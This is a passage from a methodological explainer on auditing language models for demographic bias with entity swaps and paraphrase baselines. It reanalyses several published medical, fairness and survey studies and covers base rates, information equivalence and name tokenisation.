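3. **Measure the two changes.** Read the probabilities that the model gives to each answer under all three prompts. Calculate how far the swap moved them from the original, and how far the paraphrase did.
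4. **Test the paired difference.** Subtract the paraphrase's change from the swap's change for each prompt, and test whether the average is above zero.
5. **Estimate the direction.** If there is a hypothesis about whom the model favours, use a regression to estimate which way the swap moves the answers.

The second step matters because edits that change more of the prompt also change more answers. Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could look after themselves at home. Its answer flipped for 6 percent of paraphrases that changed 5 percent of the tokens, and for 14 percent of those that changed 60 percent. If an audit compared a one-word swap with a full rewrite, almost any model would look unbiased.

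For the third step, their preferred measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions *P* and *Q* with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)],

where each sum runs over the possible answers *k*. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The paired difference for prompt *i* is then

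Δᵢ = JSD(original, swap) − JSD(original, paraphrase).

Suppose the probability of yes is 0.80 for the original prompt, 0.60 after the swap and 0.70 after the paraphrase. For the swap, *M* assigns 0.70 to yes and 0.30 to no. The first sum is 0.80 log₂(0.80/0.70) + 0.20 log₂(0.20/0.30) = 0.037, the second is 0.033, and their average is 0.035. The same calculation for the paraphrase gives 0.010, so Δ is 0.025, even though yes remains the more likely answer after either edit.

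In the regression, *y* is the log-odds of the answer of interest, and *d* is +1 when the swap goes in one direction (say, from male to female) and −1 when it goes in the other:

y(swap)ᵢ − y(paraphrase)ᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ.

With equal numbers of swaps in each direction, any effect of editing that doesn't depend on gender cancels out of β. For instance, if editing a biography always raised the log-odds by 0.3, that would add 0.3 for swaps to female and subtract 0.3 for swaps to male.

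Yang and colleagues checked the method with two controls. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked the model, "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed their answers in 87 and 96 percent of cases, far more often than after a paraphrase. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient a year older. On the 8B model, only one of five measures was significant, and barely (p = 0.046). The controls show that the method can detect a huge effect and rarely finds one where none is plausible, but not how well it detects effects of the size that most audits look for.

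### What happened to earlier findings

MedQA is a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Yang and colleagues kept 919 questions about diagnosis in which the patient's gender should not matter. The 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1 percent after a matched paraphrase. The difference is not significant, so the 14.9 percent figure is not strong evidence of gender bias.

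The 70-billion-parameter version gave a different result. It changed 7.4 percent of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0 percent after a paraphrase, with a p-value of 0.038. Gender seems to have an effect beyond wording in this model, though the raw flip rate of 7.4 percent would greatly exaggerate it. The paper's abstract gives only the figures for the smaller model.

For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) edited patients' stories and compared how four models and 36 medical students responded. Some edits swapped or removed the patient's gender. Others made the patient sound unsure ("maybe", "sort of") or added colourful language ("wow", "really"). The models and students decided whether the patient could manage at home, should come to a clinic, or needed resources such as tests. The researchers concluded that gender and style influenced the models more than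 the students.

Yang and colleagues repeated the model half of this experiment on 100 cases with two Llama 3.1 models. They compared the edits with matched paraphrases in 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change. Only five tests were significant after correction for the number of tests, all for colourful language on the 8B model. No gender edit changed the answers significantly more than a paraphrase did.

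The original comparison with humans has a separate weakness. Gourabathina and colleagues measured stability by mutual information, which is how much knowing the answer before an edit helps predict the answer after it. A model that gives every patient the same answer scores zero on this measure, even though its answers never change. If a model says yes 99 percent of the time, its score cannot exceed 0.08 bits, compared with a limit of 1 bit when answers split evenly. The models in the original study almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended further resources, so their lower scores may partly reflect how lopsided their answers were. The paraphrase tests do not show whether the models are more sensitive than the students, because no student saw a paraphrase.

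MedPerturb also shows why controlling for sampling noise is not enough. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each prompt and tested whether each edit changed the answers more than chance variation between runs would. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 passed this test, including two for gender swaps on the 70B model, but 12 of the 14 were not significant when compared with paraphrases. Some of the 12 may have failed this second test because it is stricter in other ways. It uses different measures and requires the edit to change the answers more than the paraphrase does on average, whereas the first test requires only that the answers to the original and edited prompts differ. Yang and colleagues say they cannot tell how much each difference contributed.

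Q-Pain is a set of 50 medical cases that vary the race, gender and name of a patient in pain. The original Q-Pain study found that GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, was more likely to deny pain treatment to Asian men. Yang and colleagues compared eight demographic groups in pairs and found significant differences in 5 of the 28 comparisons. In three of those five, Asian men were treated worse. In four of the five, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect.

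This casts doubt on the original finding but does not refute it. Two effects can both be significant when one is three times as large as the other, so the auditor has to test the difference between them. Yang and colleagues did so in a second experiment with only male patients. For GPT-2 Large, the conclusion depended on which harmless edit served as the baseline. Changing a White patient to an Asian one lowered the model's log-odds of giving treatment by a significant 0.087 relative to a control that added an irrelevant sentence, but by a nonsignificant 0.004 relative to a matched paraphrase.

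The second experiment tested only for worse treatment of non-White patients. For Black patients, GPT-2 Large's estimate relative to the paraphrase was +0.117, toward more treatment, with a p-value of 0.999. Yang and colleagues count this as a null result, but a one-sided p-value that close to 1 means a test in the opposite direction would have been significant.

### The amount of change and its direction

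An auditor most needs a paraphrase baseline when measuring only how much the answers change. A Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot be negative, so a shift towards yes in one prompt and a shift towards no in the next both add to the average. Random sensitivity to wording therefore produces an average above zero, and adding prompts only makes the estimate of that average more precise. The same is true of the flip rate.

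When signed effects are averaged, shifts in opposite directions cancel, and the random error in the average shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of prompts. A small but consistent effect can then be detected even if paraphrases change individual answers more. In the invented example below, the swap lowers the probability of a yes by 0.05 every time, while the paraphrases move it by 0.10 in alternating directions.

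| Prompt | Yes, original | Yes, swap | Yes, paraphrase | JSD, swap | JSD, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.0018 | 0.0073 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.0018 | 0.0073 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.0018 | 0.0073 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.0018 | 0.0073 |
| **Average** | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.0018 | 0.0073 |

The swap has a smaller effect than a paraphrase when measured by divergence, and adding more prompts like these would not change that. But the swap lowers the group's rate of yes decisions by five percentage points, while the paraphrases don't lower it at all.

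The reason is that, for small changes, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change in probability. If a swap shifts the probability by μ on average, with a standard deviation of *s* from prompt to prompt, its average squared change is μ² + s². For paraphrases with no average direction and a standard deviation of *t*, the figure is t². A test on unsigned change can therefore detect the swap only if

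μ² + s² > t².

Even when *s* and *t* are equal, the test has to detect μ², which is tiny when μ is small.

Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from the Bias-in-Bios dataset, swapped the gender in each, and asked two Alibaba models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to name the profession. Changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. The p-values for this decrease were far below 10⁻²⁰.

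The gender effect barely shows in the flip rate, since gender swaps changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. A drop of 0.5 in log-odds would lower a probability of 0.50 to 0.38, but the models were rarely that undecided. Their log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 seldom changed the answer. The models' gender effect is real and consistent but would alter few decisions on this task, though it could alter more where the evidence is weaker.

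The distinction affects the conclusion most in **DiscrimEval**. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues wrote 70 scenarios in which someone has to decide, for example, whether to approve a loan, grant a visa or make a job offer. A yes is always good for the person concerned. Their discrimination score is the signed average difference in the log-odds of a yes between a given group and a 60-year-old white man. Anthropic's Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people of colour, and was less favourable to people over 60.

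Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested the two Llama 3.1 models on the same scenarios. In the 70B model, changing "white" to "Black" raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 such comparisons they made by gender, race and age was significant against matched paraphrases. They describe the demographic signal as "statistically indistinguishable" from the model's response to a paraphrase.

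All 14 results come from tests that ignore whether a change helps or harms the person. Yang and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related divergence, the flip rate and two measures of agreement between answers. They also report the average shift of 1.00, but state that it is not one of their test statistics. They found that the swaps did not change the answers significantly more than paraphrases did. This result does not show whether paraphrases would have moved the average as much in one direction.

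They explain that their regression suits these data less well because every comparison starts from the same white 60-year-old man instead of swapping in both directions. A simpler signed test would still work. They have the log-odds for the original, the swap and the paraphrase in every scenario, so they could subtract the paraphrase's log-odds from the swap's and test whether the average of the 70 differences is zero.

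The results for age offer a rough check in the meantime. In the 70B model, changing the man's age from 60 to 20, 30, 40 or 50 moved the average log-odds by between −0.05 and +0.10, while the four race changes moved it by +0.69 to +1.00. All the edits start from the same prompts, so if any small edit tended to push the answers towards yes, the age changes should have done so too. This suggests that the race labels have a systematic effect. The evidence is not conclusive, because changing a number may disturb the text less than changing a word, and Yang and colleagues give no standard errors for these averages.

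Tamkin and colleagues had already checked in another way whether wording affected their result. They rewrote the scenarios in six styles, including a bulleted list, a first-person version and a sloppy one with typos, and repeated the demographic swaps in each. The direction of discrimination stayed the same, though emotional language strengthened the effect and a formal list weakened it. This check tests whether the effect of a swap survives rewording, while a paraphrase baseline tests whether the swap changes answers more than rewording does. A model can pass one and fail the other, as with the swap in the table above, which has the same effect on every prompt but changes the answers less than the paraphrases do.

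A signed effect also needs a control, because wording can push answers consistently in one direction. In the Q-Pain experiment, which used a signed test, all 28 matched paraphrases had a significant effect at the 5 percent level before correction. Likewise, if an auditor inserts the same word in the same place in every prompt, the average shift may reflect the word's length or rarity as well as its meaning. The auditor should therefore compare the average signed shift from the swap with the average signed shift from paraphrases or from within-group swaps, which replace one name with another from the same group.

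### When the baseline itself is faulty

A paraphrase that changes the meaning is not a neutral comparison. Yang and colleagues' small edits look harmless. In one, a woman whose arms ache when she sneezes calls the ache "fairly" intense instead of "somewhat" intense.

Larger edits are harder to match with a paraphrase. The colourful version of the same message changed so much text that the paraphrase had to be far longer than the original. The woman originally asked whether she should be worried, but in the paraphrase she asks whether she should "be worried or consider this urgent". The added words could well affect a model that is deciding whether she needs a clinic.

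Paraphrases that alter the meaning like this change the answers for legitimate reasons, so a real demographic effect has to be larger to be detected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a null result should count as a failure to distinguish the swap from the baseline, not as proof that the swap has no effect. An auditor could reduce the problem by using several paraphrases for each prompt and having people who do not know the purpose of the audit check them.

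Matching can also fail in the opposite direction, when paraphrases change too little. Of the 196 paraphrases that had to change more than 20 percent of the tokens, only 43 came within half a percentage point of their target. The rest fell short, which made it easier for the edits to show a larger effect. The five significant results for colourful language therefore call for some caution. The problem hardly affects the gender results, because 196 of the 200 paraphrases for those edits were within that tolerance.

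Small samples are a more serious problem for the null results. The excess of 1.4 percentage points that Yang and colleagues detected with 919 MedQA questions would amount to one or two answers in the 100 MedPerturb cases. They ran simulations to see which measures could detect an effect, and divergences did much better than flip rates. But the simulated swap changed the chance of a yes by a random amount that averaged zero. The simulations therefore show how well the tests find extra variability, but they show little about how well the tests find a small, consistent disadvantage, the target of most bias audits.

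The divergence measures have a practical limit as well, because they need token probabilities, which companies do not provide for some closed models, including Claude. Coupled sampling needs them too. Rauba and colleagues offer a test that uses only the answers. The auditor collects the same number of answers to the original and the edited prompt, and uses a second model to score how similar in meaning each pair of answers is. If the edit had an effect, answers to different prompts should be less alike than answers to the same prompt. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the two prompts many times and counts how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. With *B* shuffles, the p-value is

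(1 + number of shuffles with a difference at least as large) / (1 + B).

A low p-value shows that the swap changed the answers by more than sampling noise, but a paraphrase can do that too. To separate an entity effect from sensitivity to wording, an auditor could collect the same number of answers to a matched paraphrase, measure their difference from the original prompt's answers in the same way, and test over many prompts whether the swap produces a larger difference. The number of answers needs to be the same because a difference estimated from a few answers is above zero even when the prompts have identical effects, and this error is larger with fewer answers.

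For yes-or-no decisions, a signed comparison is simpler and needs no token probabilities. The auditor runs the original, the swap and the paraphrase several times each and records the share of yeses for each. The auditor then subtracts the paraphrase's share from the swap's for every prompt and averages these signed differences.

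## Base rates and the facts a model fills in

People who ask an AI model for financial advice often leave out how much money they have. The advice then has to rest on an assumption about the amount, which may depend on who is asking. An entity swap can therefore change an answer by changing the facts the model fills in. A paraphrase baseline doesn't remove this problem, because the difference comes from the entity rather than the wording.

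Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, collected 31,734 pieces of advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o for invented Indian users. The request was always the same, but the users differed in gender, education and employment and, depending on the set of prompts, in age, caste or district. No prompt mentioned how much money they had. The model also had to estimate each person's wealth, savings and monthly income, now and after following the advice.

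In the prompts without caste or district, GPT-4o estimated men's total resources at 264,700 rupees on average and women's at 165,400, a gap of 60.1 percent. The medians were much closer, at 27,000 and 25,000 rupees, a gap of 8 percent. A minority of rich profiles pulled up the averages, and age was a major factor. The model's average estimate of wealth was about 14,000 rupees for 25-year-olds and 699,000 for 70-year-olds. The difference between a typical man and woman in the audit was therefore much smaller than 60 percent.

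When the prompts named the person's district, the average gap fell to 2.5 percent. Mahajan concludes that the model relies more on gender when it has no information about geography. Age could also explain the drop. The original prompts covered thirteen ages from 18 to 70, but the 23,310 district prompts combine 777 districts, two genders, five levels of education and three employment statuses, so they can include only one age. The paper's tables list that age as 25, although its text describes the fixed age as a feature of the caste prompts. Among 25-year-olds in the original prompts, the median gap was already zero. To measure the district's effect, an auditor would have to compare prompts about people of the same age with and without a district.

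The advice differed too. In one pair, GPT-4o suggested monthly investments in a mutual fund to the man, and a recurring deposit or a post office savings scheme to the woman. This could follow from the lower estimate of her wealth, since people with little money have more reason to avoid risk, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. In the district prompts, men and women started with almost the same resources, yet the income the model projected for men was 7.5 percent higher than for women before the advice and 19.4 percent higher after it. The model may also have assumed that women earn less in similar jobs. Stating the person's wealth and likely earnings in the prompt would show whether the advice still differed.

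Leaving a detail out of a prompt doesn't make the model neutral about it. Mahajan's caste prompts included three of the groups eligible for caste-based affirmative action in India, as well as the General category, which covers people not in any eligible group. The model estimated starting resources 57,000 to 87,500 rupees lower for those three groups than for the General category. When the prompt didn't mention caste, the estimates were about the same as for the General category.

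### Information equivalence

Survey researchers face the same problem with human respondents. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, gave a formal definition of information equivalence. Suppose a survey describes a country at random as "a democracy" (Z = 1) or "not a democracy" (Z = 0), and asks whether the United States should attack it. Write B(Z) for what a respondent who reads that wording believes about the country's background features, such as its location. The two versions are information equivalent if

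B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every respondent.

Random assignment does not guarantee this, because respondents draw their conclusions after reading the text. If those conclusions affect their answers, the effect of the wording may differ in size or even direction from the effect of believing the country is a democracy.

Background features exclude the consequences of the attribute. If democracy makes countries richer, the extra wealth is part of democracy's effect, and a researcher who held wealth constant would remove that part from the estimate. A country's continent can be a background feature because it is not a result of the country's political system.

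Dafoe and colleagues expected respondents to act as "realistic Bayesians", who know roughly which features go together in the real world and update their beliefs accordingly. In July 2015 they tested this on 3,080 Americans with an experiment adapted from *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks, 2013). It describes an unnamed country that is about to acquire a nuclear bomb. They added placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, by asking what the country had been like ten years earlier. If the two versions of the description were information equivalent, the groups that read them would give the same answers on average.

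In the basic version, the groups differed on every feature. Respondents who read about a democracy thought the country was more likely to be rich, Christian and majority-white, to trade with the United States and to be its ally. They also thought it less likely to have large oil reserves. Telling respondents that the situation was general, and not about a specific country in the news, made little difference.

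The obvious remedy, adding details, helped only partly in another version of the scenario, which specified the country's alliances, trade and military strength. The groups' beliefs about alliances and trade became more similar, as did beliefs about related matters such as joint military exercises, but differences almost always remained. The groups' beliefs still differed widely on region, wealth, religion, race and oil, which the scenario did not mention.

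Adding details can even make the problem worse. For example, if the scenario is set in the Middle East, the word "democracy" may influence beliefs about religion more strongly, because democracy and religion are more closely related there than in the world as a whole.

Dafoe and colleagues' remedy is an **embedded natural experiment**, which gives respondents a reason to think that chance determined the attribute. In their scenario, a disgruntled officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy. Either the president dies and the army takes over, or the president survives and democracy continues. Where the bullet hit is unrelated to the country's religion or oil reserves, so respondents have no reason to revise their beliefs about them. This worked much better than adding details, even for the features that the details had specified, though it did not remove every difference.

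Respondents were less willing to attack a democracy in all three versions, and the effect was slightly larger with the embedded experiment. Information equivalence had failed, but that failure did not create the original result.

But an embedded experiment addresses a narrower question. This one applies to fragile democracies, and respondents may sympathise with a president who survives a shooting. To check, Dafoe and colleagues reversed the story so that the assassination of a dictator led to democracy, and found a similar effect. Chance can also be hard to convey. In an experiment about free childcare, a lottery decided which employees got a place, but winners and losers formed different impressions of the firm. Winners may have assumed that the firm offered more places.

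Dafoe and colleagues find it hard to imagine any chance process that would assign race independently of everything else about a person. This makes the method hard to use in name audits about race, which are the most common kind.

### From an assumption to an answer

A swap can change both what readers assume and how they answer without the first change causing the second. Political scientists have been arguing about this point. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024) argue in *Separate but Unequal* that Americans assume a democracy is white, and that this assumption explains most of their reluctance to attack it.

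In the first survey, of 1,626 Americans, a third of the respondents learned only whether the country was a democracy. The rest also learned whether its population was mostly white or mostly non-white. Democracy lowered support for an attack by 0.31 points on a five-point scale, both when race was unstated and when the country was mostly white. For mostly non-white countries, the drop was 0.19 points and not statistically significant. Among respondents who scored above the median for ethnocentrism, a sense that one's own culture is superior, the effect disappeared for non-white countries. In a second survey, of 2,659 people, the effect was 45.1 percent smaller for non-white countries than when race was unstated.

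Tomz and Weeks, who ran the original experiment, dispute this argument in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* (2025). They point out that it holds only if the word "democracy" makes people assume a white population and that assumption reduces their support for an attack. They reanalysed the data and found little evidence for either effect.

In Dafoe and colleagues' survey, 16 percent of respondents thought it likely that a democracy was majority-white, compared with 6 percent for a nondemocracy. None of the free descriptions that Tomz and Weeks examined mentioned skin colour. In Rathbun and colleagues' first survey, the country's race had no significant effect on support for an attack (p = 0.15). Stating the country's race did not significantly change the average effect of democracy, which was −0.31 without it and −0.25 with it.

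Tomz and Weeks also found a mistake in the reasoning. Rathbun and colleagues expected the effect to stay the same for white countries, because respondents already assume that democracies are white. But describing a nondemocracy as white should correct the assumption that nondemocracies are not white. If race explained the effect, the effect should shrink when both kinds of country are described as white, but it did not.

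Race can explain the effect only through both links, so their sizes multiply. If the word "democracy" makes an extra 10 percent of people assume that a country is white, that assumption would have to lower their support by 3.1 points, on a scale that spans only four, to produce the whole effect of 0.31 points (0.10 × 3.1). This estimate is approximate, since beliefs come in degrees and the figures come from different surveys, but it makes a purely racial explanation unlikely.

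Race could still have a smaller role. The statistics that Tomz and Weeks report imply a 95 percent interval of about −0.29 to +0.41 for the change caused by stating race, so their comparison cannot rule out a substantial contribution. A smaller effect for non-white countries would not settle the matter either, because it could mean that "democracy" works by leading people to assume a country is white, or that people who know a country is non-white care less about whether it is a democracy.

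An auditor who suspects that a language model is filling in a fact can ask the model about that fact after each version of the prompt, to see whether the swap changes it. The auditor can also state the fact in the prompt and vary it, to see whether the answer changes. In Mahajan's audit, GPT-4o's estimates of wealth changed with gender, but the audit has no evidence that wealth affected the answers, because no prompt specified anyone's wealth.

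### Different base rates, same evidence

Even a model that reasoned perfectly could fail a paired audit. Suppose that a bank uses a model to estimate whether a transaction is fraudulent, and that the base rate of fraud is 2 percent for transactions from country A and 0.5 percent for those from country B. Two transactions are otherwise identical, and their details are ten times likelier in a fraudulent transaction than in a legitimate one. By Bayes' rule,

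odds of fraud after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is 10. For country A, the odds are (0.02/0.98) × 10 = 0.204, a probability of 16.9 percent. For country B, they are (0.005/0.995) × 10 = 0.050, a probability of 4.8 percent. Swapping the country changes the correct answer by about 12 percentage points.

In log-odds, the multiplication becomes an addition:

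log-odds after = log-odds before + ln(likelihood ratio).

The evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds for both countries, so the difference between them stays at ln[(0.02/0.98) / (0.005/0.995)] = 1.40. The table shows what happens as the evidence gets stronger.

| Likelihood ratio | Fraud probability, A | Fraud probability, B | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
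| 1 (no evidence) | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.5 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 16.9% | 4.8% | 12 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 67.1% | 33.4% | 34 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 95.3% | 83.4% | 12 | 1.40 |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 98.0% | 1.5 | 1.40 |

As the evidence gets stronger, the gap in probability first widens, because the base rate matters most when the evidence is moderate. The gap nearly closes when the evidence is very strong. An audit that recorded just whether fraud was more likely than not would find a difference only in the middle row.

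An audit that reports log-odds would find the same effect in every row. Correct reasoning from different base rates can therefore produce a large effect in log-odds, even when the prompt leaves almost no doubt about the answer. Some auditors try to keep an entity's reputation from mattering by writing prompts that settle the answer. This can work for probabilities and decisions, but it does not remove a base-rate effect from the log-odds.

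Varying the strength of the evidence can help explain a gap. If the gap in log-odds grows as evidence accumulates, the model may be giving the same evidence more weight against one group. A constant gap suggests that the model starts with different estimates of fraud for the two groups, but it could also come from a fixed penalty unrelated to fraud rates. The pattern may be less clear in practice, because a model's probability of writing "fraud" may not behave like a well-reasoned estimate of how likely fraud is.

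### Confounding inside the prompt

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) found that changing one fact in a prompt can change others that should stay fixed. They had GPT-4o-mini play a shopper and varied the prices of 40 supermarket products from zero to twice the normal price. When the current price was higher, the model also gave a later expiry date, a higher price for a competing product, and a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, even though a price set at random today cannot affect what the shopper paid last time.

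The model's buying decisions were also unrealistic. Demand among 991 human participants fell as prices rose, but the simulated shoppers bought more as the price increased from zero, then less as it increased further. One plausible reason is that a high price looks less off-putting if everything else in the shop is also expensive.

Gui and Toubia blame the prompt, which can be read as either of two questions. One is what a customer would do if someone *set* the price at five dollars. The other is what customers do when the price *happens to be* five dollars, in which case the shop, its competitors and its customers may also be different. If the two questions have different answers, no model can answer both correctly from the same prompt. Name swaps are similarly ambiguous. The auditor may want to know what would happen if this applicant had a different name, while the model responds based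 on what applicants with that name are usually like.

Their remedy is to tell the model about the experiment. In the new prompt, they explained that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer did not know this. Across several generations of GPT models, this reduced the error in predicting human purchases by 1 percent to more than 60 percent. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the probability of buying fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still very large.

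The improvement may not come entirely from disclosing the randomisation. Gui and Toubia's comparison is itself a compound treatment because the new prompt also changed the model's role. The original prompt told the model it was a customer, while the new one told it that it was an expert in predicting customers' behaviour.

They also tried adding details, with mixed results. Demographic information made the simulated shoppers somewhat more realistic. But when the prompt gave the price of a competing drink, the shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, while real customers often don't check the other price. In another test, as the researchers expanded the description of each person from 14 characteristics to 30, the error fell at first and then rose. Their explanation is that mentioning a fact makes it artificially prominent. An auditor who states an applicant's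 wealth to stop the model from guessing it may likewise make wealth matter more than it normally would.

Whether an auditor should disclose the randomisation depends on what the audit is meant to estimate. A bank that wants to know how its model treats women in ordinary use should not tell the model that gender was assigned at random, because this could suppress the assumptions about women's finances that the bank needs to find. Disclosure suits the narrower question of whether gender affects the advice when gender carries no information about anything else. Disclosure also tells the model that it is in an experiment, which may change its behaviour in other ways.

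### Accurate inference, stereotype or preference

Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for judging an individual by the average of their group. The gap in the fraud example could come from an accurate belief about the group average, an inaccurate one, or something unrelated to beliefs about facts.

| Explanation | Fraud example | What would remove the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate statistical discrimination | The model relies on fraud rates of 2 and 0.5 percent, which are correct | Facts about the case that make the country irrelevant |
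| Inaccurate stereotype | The model relies on rates of 2 and 0.5 percent, but both are really 0.5 percent | The correct rates |
| Preference | The model gives both transactions the same probability of fraud but blocks only the one from country A | Neither the correct rates nor more facts |

"Preference" here means a tendency in the model's decisions that no factual assumption explains. It does not require the model to have feelings about a country.

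An auditor cannot tell from a paired difference alone which of these explanations applies, and more than one may. The auditor also needs the model's estimate of the relevant fact for each group, reliable data to compare it with, and a version of the prompt that states the fact. Even then, the model may not have based its decision on that estimate, just as a model can guess a user's race when asked without having used it in its advice.

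If a gap remains after the auditor states one fact, the model may still be assuming others, so the gap may not reflect a preference. Dafoe and colleagues found this with human respondents when they repeated a study of support for welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya. The original study included an assessment of each applicant's quality as a worker, which was meant to ensure that any remaining discrimination would reflect racial animus. The assessment made respondents' beliefs about the applicants more alike, but they still made different assumptions, depending on the applicant's name, about whether the applicant had grown up poor and would soon have another child.

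The accuracy of a base rate can also be hard to establish. The relevant fraud rate is the one for transactions like those the bank handles, which may differ from the national rate. Recorded rates may be too high for countries whose transactions investigators check more often. Even a correct average can become irrelevant once the prompt contains better information. If a loan application states the applicant's income, their group's average income usually adds little to an estimate of it, and a model that also adjusts for the average may count the same income difference twice.

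Mahajan treats the model's higher estimates for men both as support for the dataset's validity, because Indian economic surveys show differences in the same direction, and as evidence of bias. These claims are compatible, but the claim of bias needs a further premise about what a financial adviser may infer from gender. Agreement in direction also does not show that the differences are the right size.

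### When a difference is correct, and when it is unfair

Sometimes a model should treat groups differently. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the American military draft, which applies to men but not to women. A model that says both have the same obligations is wrong. They built a benchmark of about 16,000 questions to test whether models distinguish between groups when they should, and found that existing methods of reducing bias can make models worse at this. A paired audit that counted every difference as bias would give a model a better score for failing to make these distinctions.

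A base rate can be accurate and still be an unlawful reason for a decision. A Los Angeles utility required larger pension contributions from its female employees because women live longer on average. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that this was illegal sex discrimination. Many of those women would not live longer than the average man, yet all of them had to pay more. In 2011, the European Union's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums.

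There is also a moral objection that does not depend on the law. A bank that keeps blocking an honest customer's payments because the customer is from country A makes that customer suffer for other people's fraud. If the base rate results from past discrimination, acting on it may prolong the harm. For instance, a group's low average wealth can become a reason to deny its members the loans and investment advice that would help them build wealth.

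These positions conflict less than they appear to. In the draft example, a person's sex settles the legal question, so the model should give different answers for men and women. In the fraud and pension examples, group membership only changes the probability of something about an individual, so a difference in the answers needs a justification. That justification depends on how accurate the rate is, how much a mistake would harm the person, and whether better information is available. Such a difference is hard to justify in financial advice, where the model can ask the user how much money she has.

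### Do invented countries solve the problem?

An auditor could try to eliminate real base rates by inventing the countries. No one has fraud statistics for Norvelia or Qarastan, so any difference in a model's answers might seem unjustified.

The democratic-peace experiments give a reason for doubt, because respondents filled in the wealth, religion and race of a country that had no name. In every version, they also thought the scenario was more typical of the Middle East and North Africa than of Western Europe. An invented name may give a further clue by sounding like names from a particular region. Norvelia could suggest northern Europe and Qarastan could suggest central Asia, along with whatever a model associates with those places.

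Auditors can reduce this problem by using many invented names and assigning them at random. To study the effect of democracy, for example, they can call Norvelia a democracy in half the prompts and Qarastan a democracy in the other half, so the names' effects cancel out. They can also run placebo tests, asking the model where each country is and how rich it is, and discard names that produce very different answers. Neither step prevents the model from assuming that a democracy is richer.

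Invented countries are less useful for detecting bias against real ones. A model may treat Norvelia and Qarastan identically and still treat Algeria worse than Sweden because of what its training data contain about them. Replacing Algeria with an invented country removes the associations the audit is meant to find.

Keeping the real names preserves those associations, and a familiar name also fixes many facts that an invented one leaves open. In a related survey experiment, Dafoe and two other colleagues found that naming Iran as the country made respondents' background beliefs more alike, though not identical. But swapping Sweden for Algeria changes all those facts at once, so the audit cannot meet information equivalence for any single attribute, such as religion or democracy.

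Invented countries may be most useful as a comparison. An auditor can attach the same facts to Sweden, Algeria and a range of invented names. If the model's answers differ much more between Sweden and Algeria than among the invented countries, the model is probably responding to something it associates with the real ones. That could still be an accurate base rate, a stereotype or a preference.

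## How often an entity appears in the training data

Emily is a more common name than Lakisha, so a language model has probably read far more sentences about people called Emily. That difference alone can change an answer. A rare name may be split into several tokens, and the model has had fewer chances to learn how people use it. A common name may owe most of its mentions to one famous person. These effects can occur even if the model doesn't associate a group with anything good or bad. They can also occur with countries, and with group labels that are rare because writers usually don't mention a trait they expect readers to assume.

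### How a model reads a name

Before a model processes a prompt, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer words take several. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, give the example of Emily, which can be a single token, and Emilee, which can become "Emi" and "lee". The model has a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, so it starts from one embedding for Emily but has to combine two for Emilee, whose pieces also occur in other words.

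Nayeem and Rafiei ran 497,583 first names through 12 tokenisers, including those of GPT-5 and Llama 3.1. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokeniser, and 4,052 were in all 12. Among 7,469 fairly common names with clear racial and gender associations, 64.8 percent of White men's names were a single token in at least one tokeniser, compared with 35.1 percent of White women's, 25.2 percent of Black men's and 12.1 percent of Black women's.

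Name frequency and length explain only part of why Black names are less likely than White names to be a single token. After adjusting for both, the odds that a Black name was a single token were still 0.42 times the odds for a White name. But frequency here is the number of Florida voters with the name, which may differ from how often the name appears in training text.

### Rare names in older models

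Researchers first studied these effects in models much smaller than today's. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted 3,757 American first names in reconstructions of the training data for four models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. In one collection of web pages, the median White man's name appeared 163,014 times and the median Black woman's name 16,843 times. BERT had a single token for 61.9 percent of the White men's names and 8.1 percent of the Black women's.

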